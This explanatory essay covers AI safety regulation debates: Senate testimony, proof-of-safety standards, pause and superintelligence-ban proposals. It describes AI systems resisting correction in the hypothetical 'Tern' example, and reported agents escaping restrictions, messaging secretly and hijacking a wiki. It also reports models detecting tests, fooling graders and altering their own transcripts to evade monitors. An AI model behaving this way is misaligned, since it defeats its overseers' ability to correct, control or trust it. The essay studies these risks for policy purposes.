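Russell, Bengio and Amodei each thought that a developer should have to show that a powerful system is safe before releasing it, but they disagreed somewhat about what that would require. Russell hoped for mathematical guarantees eventually, Bengio wanted to ban powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe", and Amodei wanted models to pass a set of tests.

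### Why a system might resist correction

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described the usual way of building AI as making a machine that is good at achieving objectives and then giving it one. The danger is that the objective leaves out something people care about. Russell called this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

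Russell's main example was social media. Companies trained their recommendation algorithms to maximize clicks, and he thought the algorithms had learned to manipulate users, partly because people with extreme tastes are easier to predict. The evidence came from theory and simulations, since the platforms had not let outside researchers run large experiments.

A recommendation algorithm can't do much to stop an engineer from replacing it, but a more capable system might be able to. Suppose a hospital uses Tern, the imaginary model from earlier, to make its waiting list as short as possible. Tern shortens the list by making appointments harder to request. The staff notice and decide to change the objective. The list will go back up to 5,000 names if they succeed and drop to 1,000 if they fail. Since Tern's only objective is a shorter list, its best plan is one that makes the staff fail, perhaps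 by hiding the missing patients or running a copy of itself somewhere else.

This can happen even if Tern isn't conscious and nobody has programmed it with a survival instinct. Avoiding correction helps with almost any fixed objective, because a system can't pursue its old objective after someone switches it off or rewrites it. Russell added that a more intelligent system could also acquire resources and deceive people for the same reason.

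The example assumes that Tern has one fixed objective and can plan around the staff. Large language models aren't given a fixed objective, but Russell thought this made things worse. The models learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell things, win office or find a spouse. A model might pick up these goals too, and nobody can look inside it to check. Russell thought this could explain why Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, kept telling a reporter to leave his wife.

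This part of the argument seems weaker. As Russell said, goals learned this way don't have to be consistent, so a model might argue for climate policy with one user and against it with another. Such a model would be unpredictable, but it might not pursue any goal long enough to have a reason to resist correction. The argument is stronger if developers train the model to carry out long tasks.

### Russell's burden of proof

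Russell rejected the idea that nobody can regulate AI. Governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, he wrote, and in each case the provider has to show that the product meets safety criteria before selling it. He thought the same requirement should apply to AI developers, even if they can't meet it.

Russell then admitted that nobody yet knew how to write the most important criterion, a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence, or how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them. Developers also had no standard safe design to copy, whereas builders of nuclear plants have one. He compared the existing methods for making chatbots behave to reactors that "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently".

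Russell proposed a list of prohibited behaviors as an interim measure. A system would have to come off the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists build biological weapons or defamed real people. He suggested that the list might also include revealing secrets from the training data. The company could sell the system again once it showed that the behavior would never recur. Developers would also need a kill switch that worked on every copy of the system. Russell said that a system could meet all these requirements and still be dangerous.

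Requiring proof of safety was partly meant to change how companies spend their money. Russell told the senators that roughly $10 billion a month was going into startups working on artificial general intelligence, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, so no agency could keep up. But a company that might lose its product would have a strong reason to learn how the product works.

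Applied strictly, Russell's list would probably have required a recall of every major chatbot on the market in 2023. He testified that ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of taking part in bribery. He also described an MIT exercise in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students within an hour. Russell said it would be "no excuse" for developers to say that preventing all this is too hard.

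A recall might also come too late to stop the worst behaviors. If Tern has already copied itself to computers its developer doesn't control, taking it off the market won't remove the copies. The kill switch is meant for that case, but it might fail on a system that resists correction.

Russell also acknowledged that criminals and hostile governments would ignore the rules. His long-term answer was to build computers that run a program only if it comes with a proof of safety that the hardware can check. Today's computers run any program they don't recognize as malicious. Because very few companies can make advanced chips, governments might be able to require this change, though Russell called it "a huge lift".

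### Bengio's shorter timeline

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, said he used to expect human-level AI in a few decades to a century, but now expected it in a few years to a couple of decades. The method behind ChatGPT wasn't very new, but adding so much data and computing had improved the results far more than he expected. He thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing, and that researchers might be close to finding them.

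He worried most about the short end of this range, because scientists, regulators and international bodies would probably not be ready if human-level AI arrived within five years. He also expected superhuman AI to follow, because computers have advantages over brains. Computers can learn from many sources at once and copy what they learn to other machines.

Bengio described three ways AI could cause major harm. People might use it as a weapon, such as by designing a virus. They might also cause harm unintentionally, as when a lender's algorithm is biased against people of color or an officer trusts a slightly wrong recommendation during a nuclear crisis. Finally, humans might lose control of a system whose goal requires it to stay switched on. He thought this last danger could emerge in as little as a few years.

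Bengio explained the control problem by comparing an AI's objective to a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so the other party can follow the wording while defeating its purpose, even if they fully understand that purpose. Someone who writes an objective for an AI has the same problem. People usually close loopholes after someone has used them, which is fine for a tax law, but Bengio feared that with superhuman AI there might be only a few chances to get it right.

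He advised governments to look at who has access to a system, whether its goals match people's intentions, how intelligent it is, and what it can do in the world. This advice is useful because it doesn't depend entirely on proving that a system's goals are right. If nobody can prove anything about Tern's goals, the developer can still keep it away from bank accounts and laboratories. This protection weakens as systems get better at persuading people to act for them.

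Within each country, Bengio wanted licenses, independent audits, and a documented safety analysis before training, before release and afterward. He also suggested criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities. For very advanced AI that may form its own goals, he wanted strict requirements or bans on development "until we have clear evidence of their safety". This proposal came closer than any other at the hearing to requiring proof of safety before superintelligence is built, whereas Russell's rule applied to deploying or selling a system.

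Bengio's example was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. But ChatGPT's developers already used a form of it to make answers more polite and accurate. A law would therefore have to specify which uses are dangerous, and Bengio did not identify them.

He wanted an international treaty and a UN agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with trade barriers to pressure countries that refuse to comply. He told the senators that the United States would need to agree with China on safety rules.

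He also wanted the world to spend as much on making AI safe as on making it more capable. Some of the money would go to a network of secure, nonprofit laboratories that would develop defenses against rogue AI. He said the network should include several countries in case one of their governments stopped being democratic, and he thought the G7 countries or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance could start it. He acknowledged that the laboratories would have to be careful not to create rogue AI themselves.

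Bengio estimated that good regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", which would lower a 10 percent risk to 0.1 percent. He said the figure came from his calculations but didn't explain them to the senators, and he had just told them that the timeline was very uncertain. The figure is probably best read as a sign that he thought regulation would help a lot.

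### Amodei's biology study

Amodei (2023) began *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* by explaining why he builds a technology he thinks is so dangerous. He said that its benefits could be enormous, that giving it up would leave it to America's adversaries, and that safety research often needs powerful models.

He then explained why Congress should plan for the models of two or three years later. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these gains multiplied the effective resources behind the biggest models by about 6 to 20 a year, or 32 to 400 over two years. That range is wide, and ability doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to resources, but even the low end is fast compared with the pace of Congress.

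Amodei divided the risks by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy violations and misinformation, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks were two to three years away and came from people misusing AI that had become good at science and engineering. Long-term risks came from systems that act with little supervision, and at the extreme included a threat to humanity as a whole. He thought the long-term risks were real but too abstract to legislate about directly, and suggested that dealing with nearer dangers would be good practice for handling them.

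Amodei spent most of his testimony on biology. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months, studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the necessary steps require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the public. The researchers found that 2023 models could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

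Amodei described these results only in general terms and offered senators a private briefing on the rest. That is sensible for research on weapons, but it meant the public couldn't check the study. The forecast also depended on extrapolation. A model that can do half the steps in a process may soon do the rest, or the rest may be much harder.

His main request was a "testing and auditing regime". New models would have to pass safety tests during training and again before release, and outside groups and government security experts would run some of the tests. Tests for whether a model can help with weapons would come first, but others could check whether it can escape human control. Testing at regular points during training partly solves a problem with licensing, because an examiner could inspect a half-trained Tern and stop its training before it became more dangerous.

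Amodei wrote that because AI systems are so hard to control, strict standards might slow development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Chief executives rarely tell Congress this about their own industry. Amodei hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards.

He also acknowledged that the tests were poor. Companies could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviors without releasing it widely, but the tests are supposed to make that release safe. He expected that at least one model would pass and then turn out to be dangerous, so he supported recalls too. Without better measurement, he said, the system would be "a rubber stamp". He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee the work, but he didn't mind which agency did it as long as it started soon, with a target of 2025 or 2026.

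### What Blumenthal and Hawley took from the testimony

Blumenthal already wanted an agency, and the testimony seems to have made his plans for it more ambitious. He said it should be "not just a reactive body" that writes rules. It should fund research into countermeasures, such as ways to stop an AI that resists being turned off, and have real power to enforce its rules. He called this a "cop on the AI beat" and said the agency should also help develop AI's equivalent of seat belts and air bags.

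He also asked whether companies should have to report serious incidents, as airlines do, and all three witnesses said they should. Amodei didn't think a reporting requirement would hold back innovation. Blumenthal was less interested in stopping development. He said some experts wanted a pause, but "I don't think it's going to happen", because companies were in a gold rush.

He made the forecasts sound more certain than they were when he told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's estimate of two to three years was about biological weapons, and he replied that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio repeated that superhuman AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away.

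The press release Senator Richard Blumenthal's office issued the next day, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, has a section on rogue AI that includes Bengio's factor of 100 and Russell's comments on recalls. It doesn't mention Amodei's biology forecast, the most specific and urgent warning of the afternoon.

Hawley worried more about who would own the technology. He described the "true nightmare" as a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and act like governments. When he questioned Amodei, Amodei confirmed that Google had invested in Anthropic and said a reported stake of at least 10 percent sounded about right. Hawley also asked about the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. His priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, and he wanted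 people to be able to sue.

These two worries can conflict. Expensive proofs of safety would favor the biggest companies, and limiting access to powerful models, as Bengio wanted, would leave fewer people in control of them. Bengio saw this and proposed that many license holders be required to have public funding or a public-interest mission. Hawley didn't take up that idea, but he asked each witness what Congress should do right away. Russell wanted an agency and removal from the market, Bengio wanted heavy spending on safety, and Amodei wanted tests.

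The framework the two senators published that September did not specify what a developer would have to prove. Russell returned to the subject in December at a Senate AI forum on "doomsday scenarios". *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) drew partly on his July testimony.

### What would count as proof?

Engineers can show that something is safe by reasoning from how it works, or by trying it many times and counting failures. Nuclear safety relies heavily on reasoning. Russell told the subcommittee that, as he understood it, designers originally had to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since tightened to once in 10 million years. With 400 reactors worldwide, the old standard would allow an accident about every 25 years, and the new one about every 25,000 years.

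Designers can make such calculations because they understand the materials and how parts fail. Nobody understands a large language model nearly as well. Tern's developer can look at the billions of numbers inside it but can't work out from them what it will do.

A mathematical proof also needs a precise statement to prove. It might be possible to prove that a program never sends its own files to another computer, but "Tern will not harm anyone" is too vague to prove, and Bengio's comparison with contracts suggests that any precise version would leave something out. A valid proof could then still fail to rule out the danger. People will probably be able to prove only narrow properties, though a proof that a model can't copy itself would be valuable.

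Testers can count failures without understanding the system, but they need many trials. If they run 3,000 independent trials of Tern without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If people use it a million times a day, it could still fail almost 1,000 times daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

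The trials must also resemble real use. Russell's research group studied Go programs that were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style that wouldn't trouble a human opponent. The programs' games against normal opponents had not revealed this weakness. When millions of people use an AI, some of them with bad intentions, someone will eventually try the kind of unusual input that exposes such a weakness.

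Regulators approve some medicines without anyone knowing exactly how they work, because clinical trials show that they are effective. This is a good argument for Amodei's tests over Russell's guarantees, but the comparison is limited. Unlike a medicine, a capable model might deceptively appear harmless during testing, as Lee had warned in May, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't expose the deception.

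Nobody could prove in 2023 that a superintelligent system would be safe, so a law that required full proof would have worked as a ban. Russell accepted this. He also said there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", because an AI that harms people isn't good AI. But there is a tradeoff, because a proof requirement would also hold back harmless systems whose developers couldn't prove they were safe. Russell himself estimated that general-purpose AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, so the delay could be very expensive.

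Whether to require proof of safety depends mostly on whether people could recover from a mistake. Releasing a system, watching it closely and recalling it if necessary makes sense when people could repair the damage, but not when the mistake would be permanent and nobody would be left to recall the system. The requirement is therefore much easier to defend for superintelligence than for the chatbots that made up most of the market in 2023. But Russell couldn't say where one category ends and the other begins.

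### How the forecasts have fared

The two to three years in Amodei's biology forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The best public test of the forecast gives it little support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks, so this trial is much better evidence.

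The trial matters because models were already scoring higher than experts on written biology tests. A novice may not know what to ask, or may struggle to follow good advice in the lab. Amodei's argument was mostly about missing knowledge, and the result suggests that practical skill is a separate obstacle.

The trial doesn't refute him, though. The models it used came from the beginning of his window, and newer ones are much better. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist who lacks only a few specialized steps might benefit more. Finally, failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none.

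Anthropic's judgments are closer to what Amodei predicted. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

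A company may treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, so the September decision doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 could guide someone through an attack. But in 2023 Anthropic had described only early signs of danger. The forecast looks roughly right about the direction, though nobody has shown publicly that AI can now fill in "all the missing pieces".

Amodei had called autonomous AI a long-term problem, but it arrived at about the same time as his medium-term one. In 2023 he told Blumenthal that Auto-GPT, the program that had frightened Marcus, wasn't very effective but might be "a taste of the future". By 2026 companies were selling agents widely, and OpenAI's agents had broken into computers at Hugging Face, a behavior on Russell's list.

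Russell underestimated what language models would be able to do. In July 2023 he wrote that they had trouble with complex plans and couldn't reliably add large numbers, and that nobody had any idea how they might match a great scientific achievement. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He may still have been right that larger models alone wouldn't be enough, since developers also changed their training methods. He had also warned against relying on these weaknesses, because many groups were working to remove them.

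It is too early to judge Bengio's range, which extended to a couple of decades. Even the five years he worried about at the hearing don't end until July 2028. In comments to the federal government's National AI Advisory Committee, his estimate for loss of control was "maybe in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". After Trump returned to office, Bengio spoke of major risks within five to ten years, according to The Independent, and said that people should feel the urgency in case it was only three.

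## The case for pausing, slowing or banning development

In March 2023, four months before they testified, Russell and Bengio joined Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other technology leaders and scientists in signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4. The signatories wanted governments to "institute a moratorium" if the labs didn't pause, according to a March 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A Senate Armed Services subcommittee discussed the idea in April 2023, and Hawley raised it again near the end of the May 16 hearing.

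### The six-month pause in May 2023

Hawley asked each witness whether the letter's signatories were right. He described their request as a halt to "any further AI development". Marcus, who had signed, corrected him, saying that the letter covered only systems like a future GPT-5 and that the signatories wanted more research on trustworthy AI. He put the number of signatories at about 27,000.

But Marcus, the only signatory among the witnesses, didn't defend the pause itself. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and that the focus should be on a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases. He later told Booker that a pause wasn't realistic and that he had signed to call attention to the problems.

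Altman objected to pausing for a fixed period. He said he was "not really sure what we do then" after six months, and asked whether everyone would pause for another six. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected OpenAI would someday find something it didn't understand and need to pause, but he hadn't seen a reason to yet.

Altman also said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, which meant not before November. A six-month pause that began in March would have ended in September. On his account, the pause would have burdened OpenAI very little, but it also wouldn't have changed much there. It might have helped competitors, who could have spent the six months catching up with GPT-4 without breaking the letter's terms.

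Montgomery wanted companies to use the time to work on ethics and responsible technology. Hawley asked whether a pause wouldn't help with that, and she said she wasn't sure how practical a pause was. Hawley took up the point about practicality and moved on to his proposal to let people sue.

Blumenthal and Booker then rejected the pause for different reasons. Blumenthal said "the world won't wait" and worried about adversaries who were moving ahead, a problem Congress can't solve by passing a law. Booker said no body existed to enforce a pause. Congress could create one, and Booker had argued that same morning for a federal AI agency. Blumenthal put a memorandum from the Future of Life Institute into the record, but nobody from the institute testified.

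### The idea returns, mostly outside hearings

By early 2026, several heads of AI companies were more open to slowing down in principle. Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected these statements in support of a bill that would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, 2026). Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the bill on March 25.

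Conditional statements like these are easy to make, since the condition may never hold. But they are a fairly good argument for a binding limit. If each company would slow down only when its rivals do, a law that covers all of them would remove part of the problem, though not competition from other countries.

On April 16, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, not a formal hearing, with executives, academics and policy experts called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, said he recognized that AI was here to stay, then asked whether anyone thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously.

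The other answers reported in the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) also fell far short of a pause. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress didn't act on national security concerns. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, told the members that their constituents looked to them, rather than to companies, for protection. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put guardrails in place, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". The roundtable suggests that members of both parties were frightened, but it gives less evidence that they agreed on what to do.

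Sanders held a public panel with American and Chinese researchers later that month. It wasn't a hearing either, because he was in the minority and chaired no committee. The best available account is Citizen Portal's *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated April 30, so some details may be wrong. It lists Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance as panelists.

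Krueger called the situation an "acute crisis" because researchers have no reliable way to make autonomous AI agents share human goals. Tegmark thought the chance of a civilization-ending outcome might be higher than the usual estimates. The Beijing dean worried about the gap between public beliefs about AI and the reality, and said current systems process information without humanlike understanding. The panelists compared the diplomatic problem to Cold War arms control, in which rivals cooperated because both could lose everything. They thought existing summits and UN talks were fragmented and too slow.

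Sanders held a private briefing for senators on September 16. According to the plans Stan described, they would hear from Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra for an hour, and the topics would include a pause in AI development. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Tegmark co-founded the institute that published the 2023 letter, which the speakers at the April panel had also cited.

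### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. On September 23, Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, which combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

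Recent accidents were a large part of the sponsors' case for a ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

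The sponsors also cited the companies' own promises. Meta had said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems could no longer be operated safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. These promises let each company decide when its systems have reached that point, and the bill would take that decision away from the companies.

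Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

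The first definition is broad. A system that matches an ordinary person at many tasks is much weaker than superintelligence in the usual sense, and some models on sale in 2026 arguably qualify. The developer of Tern, the imaginary model from earlier, might have expected a ban on superintelligence not to apply to it, but would need legal advice under this wording. News reports on the version unveiled on September 23 describe AI that "exceeds" human ability, which would be somewhat narrower, but a court would still need to know which humans and which tasks.

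The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. In September of that year, Anthropic assessed that Claude Opus 5.5 might already be able to help design such weapons. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. That is probably his intention, but how much of today's AI remained legal would depend on how the regulator interpreted these phrases.

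That regulator would be a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers. The pause would last until the department was running and had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier AI at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

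This answers Altman's question better than the 2023 letter did, because the pause has a purpose and a next step. But officials control when it ends. A president who disliked the law could end the pause early by approving weak rules, or accidentally prolong it by leaving the department's jobs unfilled. In the week of the bill's release, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

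Several employees of AI companies supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), which reported both statements, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

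Some people who shared the sponsors' fears still withheld support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Casar acknowledged that others objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

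### Kokotajlo's testimony

A week later, on September 30, Kokotajlo presented the first full case for slowing down at a formal hearing, testifying to the Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chaired. He had resigned from OpenAI partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

He began by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, so that AI systems design and train their successors. AIs already write almost all the code at these companies, he said, and the companies are starting to train them to do the rest of the research. He guessed that the companies had about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028.

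The group of agents that attacked Hugging Face had about 1,000 members. Kokotajlo expected a company with automated research to have groups hundreds of times larger. He thought human staff, who are now like managers with AI employees, would become more like the board of directors of a company whose employees are all AIs. They would rely on AI-generated explanations to follow what was happening as the pace kept increasing. He quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, who had written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

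The arrangement is dangerous if the AIs' goals differ from the humans' goals. Kokotajlo said that current AIs sometimes pursue goals other than the ones they were given, and sometimes hide it. At Hugging Face, the agents took actions they knew were outside their assigned tasks. They had apparently gone through some alignment training, which is meant to make a system pursue its developers' intended goals, and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. Kokotajlo called alignment "more like psychology than engineering" and feared that companies would mistake a temporary patch for a solution.

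Kokotajlo also thought that misbehavior would become much harder to notice, for three reasons. AIs increasingly realize when someone is testing them, so their behavior in tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they behave elsewhere. Developers have learned a lot by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but he said this "golden era" seemed to be ending. AIs are also becoming better than any human at hacking. Some have already tried to fool the systems that grade them and to alter the transcripts of their own activity, so a misaligned AI might succeed in hiding what it had done.

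These problems are worse in combination. A company that can't trust its tests might read the model's reasoning instead, or check the logs if that fails. Kokotajlo argued that all these methods could fail at about the same time, just as the company hands its research over to the models.

One difficulty with this argument is that good behavior can't count against it. If models "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", as Selsam wrote, then a year without incidents could mean that alignment is working or that the models have learned to hide their misalignment. Researchers can partly address this by giving a model a hidden goal and seeing whether colleagues find it. There is also some direct evidence for Kokotajlo's worry. Stan reported that no monitoring system caught OpenAI's models when they hijacked a German wiki for two months. Two outside researchers found out by searching the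 internet, which suggests that the models were still leaving traces in 2026.

Researchers disagree more about the timing than about the danger. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20 percent chance that, before 2029, AI research would speed itself up enough to produce AIs better than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that either estimate was high enough to require a serious plan, which seems right given how drastic the change would be and that it could come within about two years.

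The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was much more transparency about the AI industry. OpenAI had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, six days on site to investigate only one of several incidents. Kokotajlo compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

The second proposal was to move computing power away from the race to automate research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. Kokotajlo suggested reducing this to about 10 percent, with the rest going to useful products, safety research and lower prices. He noted that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but had not yet meaningfully done so, and he wanted the government to intervene.

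### How much would the 10 percent limit slow things down?

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 500 of them for AI research. A 10 percent limit would cut those 500 units to 100. But if the company keeps growing and the limit stays at 10 percent, it could use 500 units for research again once it has 5,000 in total. That takes about 2.3 doublings, or roughly two years and four months if its computing power doubles every year and about 14 months if it doubles every six months.

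By then, a company without the limit would be using 2,500 units for research, five times as much as the limited company. But the limited company's research budget would be growing as fast as before. A fixed percentage therefore mostly causes a single delay, rather than slowing growth permanently.

The real delay could be shorter or longer than this arithmetic suggests. Researchers would presumably cancel their least promising experiments first, so a fivefold cut in computing power might slow progress less than fivefold. The company could also sell the 400 units it freed and use the income to buy more chips. But if AI research speeds itself up, slowing it early would lengthen the delay, because there would be fewer discoveries to speed up later research.

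Kokotajlo proposed judging whether pacing is real by whether the trendlines of progress toward automated research "bend downwards". Under a fixed 10 percent limit, the lines might bend at first and then return to their old slope. Keeping the slope lower would require a percentage that falls over time or a limit on total research computing. The limits on growth rates proposed in the SAFE AI Act draft come closer to this.

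### "Pause to do what?"

The day after Sanders announced his bill, Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reported a reply from Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI. Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" and argued that a pause could increase the risk of an AI takeover.

Altman asked essentially the same question in 2023, and it is a good one because time alone doesn't make a model safer. A pause could also make things worse if, for example, companies kept buying chips during it and then used them all at once, making later progress faster and harder to follow.

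By early December, supporters of a pause had given several answers. One came from Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and had recently joined its board. Speaking as a private citizen on Patel's podcast, he said he would pause progress on AI algorithms until the labs can secure their models' weights and research secrets. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he feared that China could otherwise steal the technology while AI was rapidly improving itself, and that American labs would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

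This answer is useful because it sets a specific task and a way to tell when it is finished. Outside experts could try to break in and steal the weights, and the pause could end once they had repeatedly failed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized Christiano's view as a pause until both security and alignment are ready. Alignment is harder to check, and the wait for it might be long, because Christiano thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

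In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) imagined a company that stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on new capabilities, and moves the staff who worked on them to alignment and products. The company would define the pause to fit its own teams and would resume training if others didn't follow. This answers Patel fairly well for a voluntary pause. A legal pause couldn't be so flexible, because companies allowed to define it themselves would choose a definition that suited them.

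In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland (2026) called for a pause on AI research as soon as possible, to signal seriousness to China and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thought many years of slowdown were necessary. Amodei, to whom he was replying, still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's group thus wanted more than the 10 percent limit Kokotajlo had suggested to the Senate two months earlier.

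Other objections concern the timing of a pause. The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil included the worry that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". Waiting could make the public better informed, but it would leave less time to act. Others worry that development would never restart. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compared them to someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She argued that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. That is persuasive for most useful technologies, though some countries abandoned nuclear power for decades despite its benefits.

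### What each limit would have to measure

To enforce a pause on large training runs, inspectors would mostly need to detect runs above the stated level. Such runs need huge numbers of chips in a few data centers, so a government could check electricity use, chip records and the companies' own reports. Sanders's data center bill would be even easier to enforce because construction sites are hard to hide, but it would not restrict training in existing data centers.

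Christiano's pause on algorithms would be far harder to enforce, because a researcher can think of a new idea anywhere and test it on a modest number of chips. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection seems exaggerated for training runs that fill a data center. It is much stronger for small experiments, and more frontier development will be possible at that scale as training becomes more efficient.

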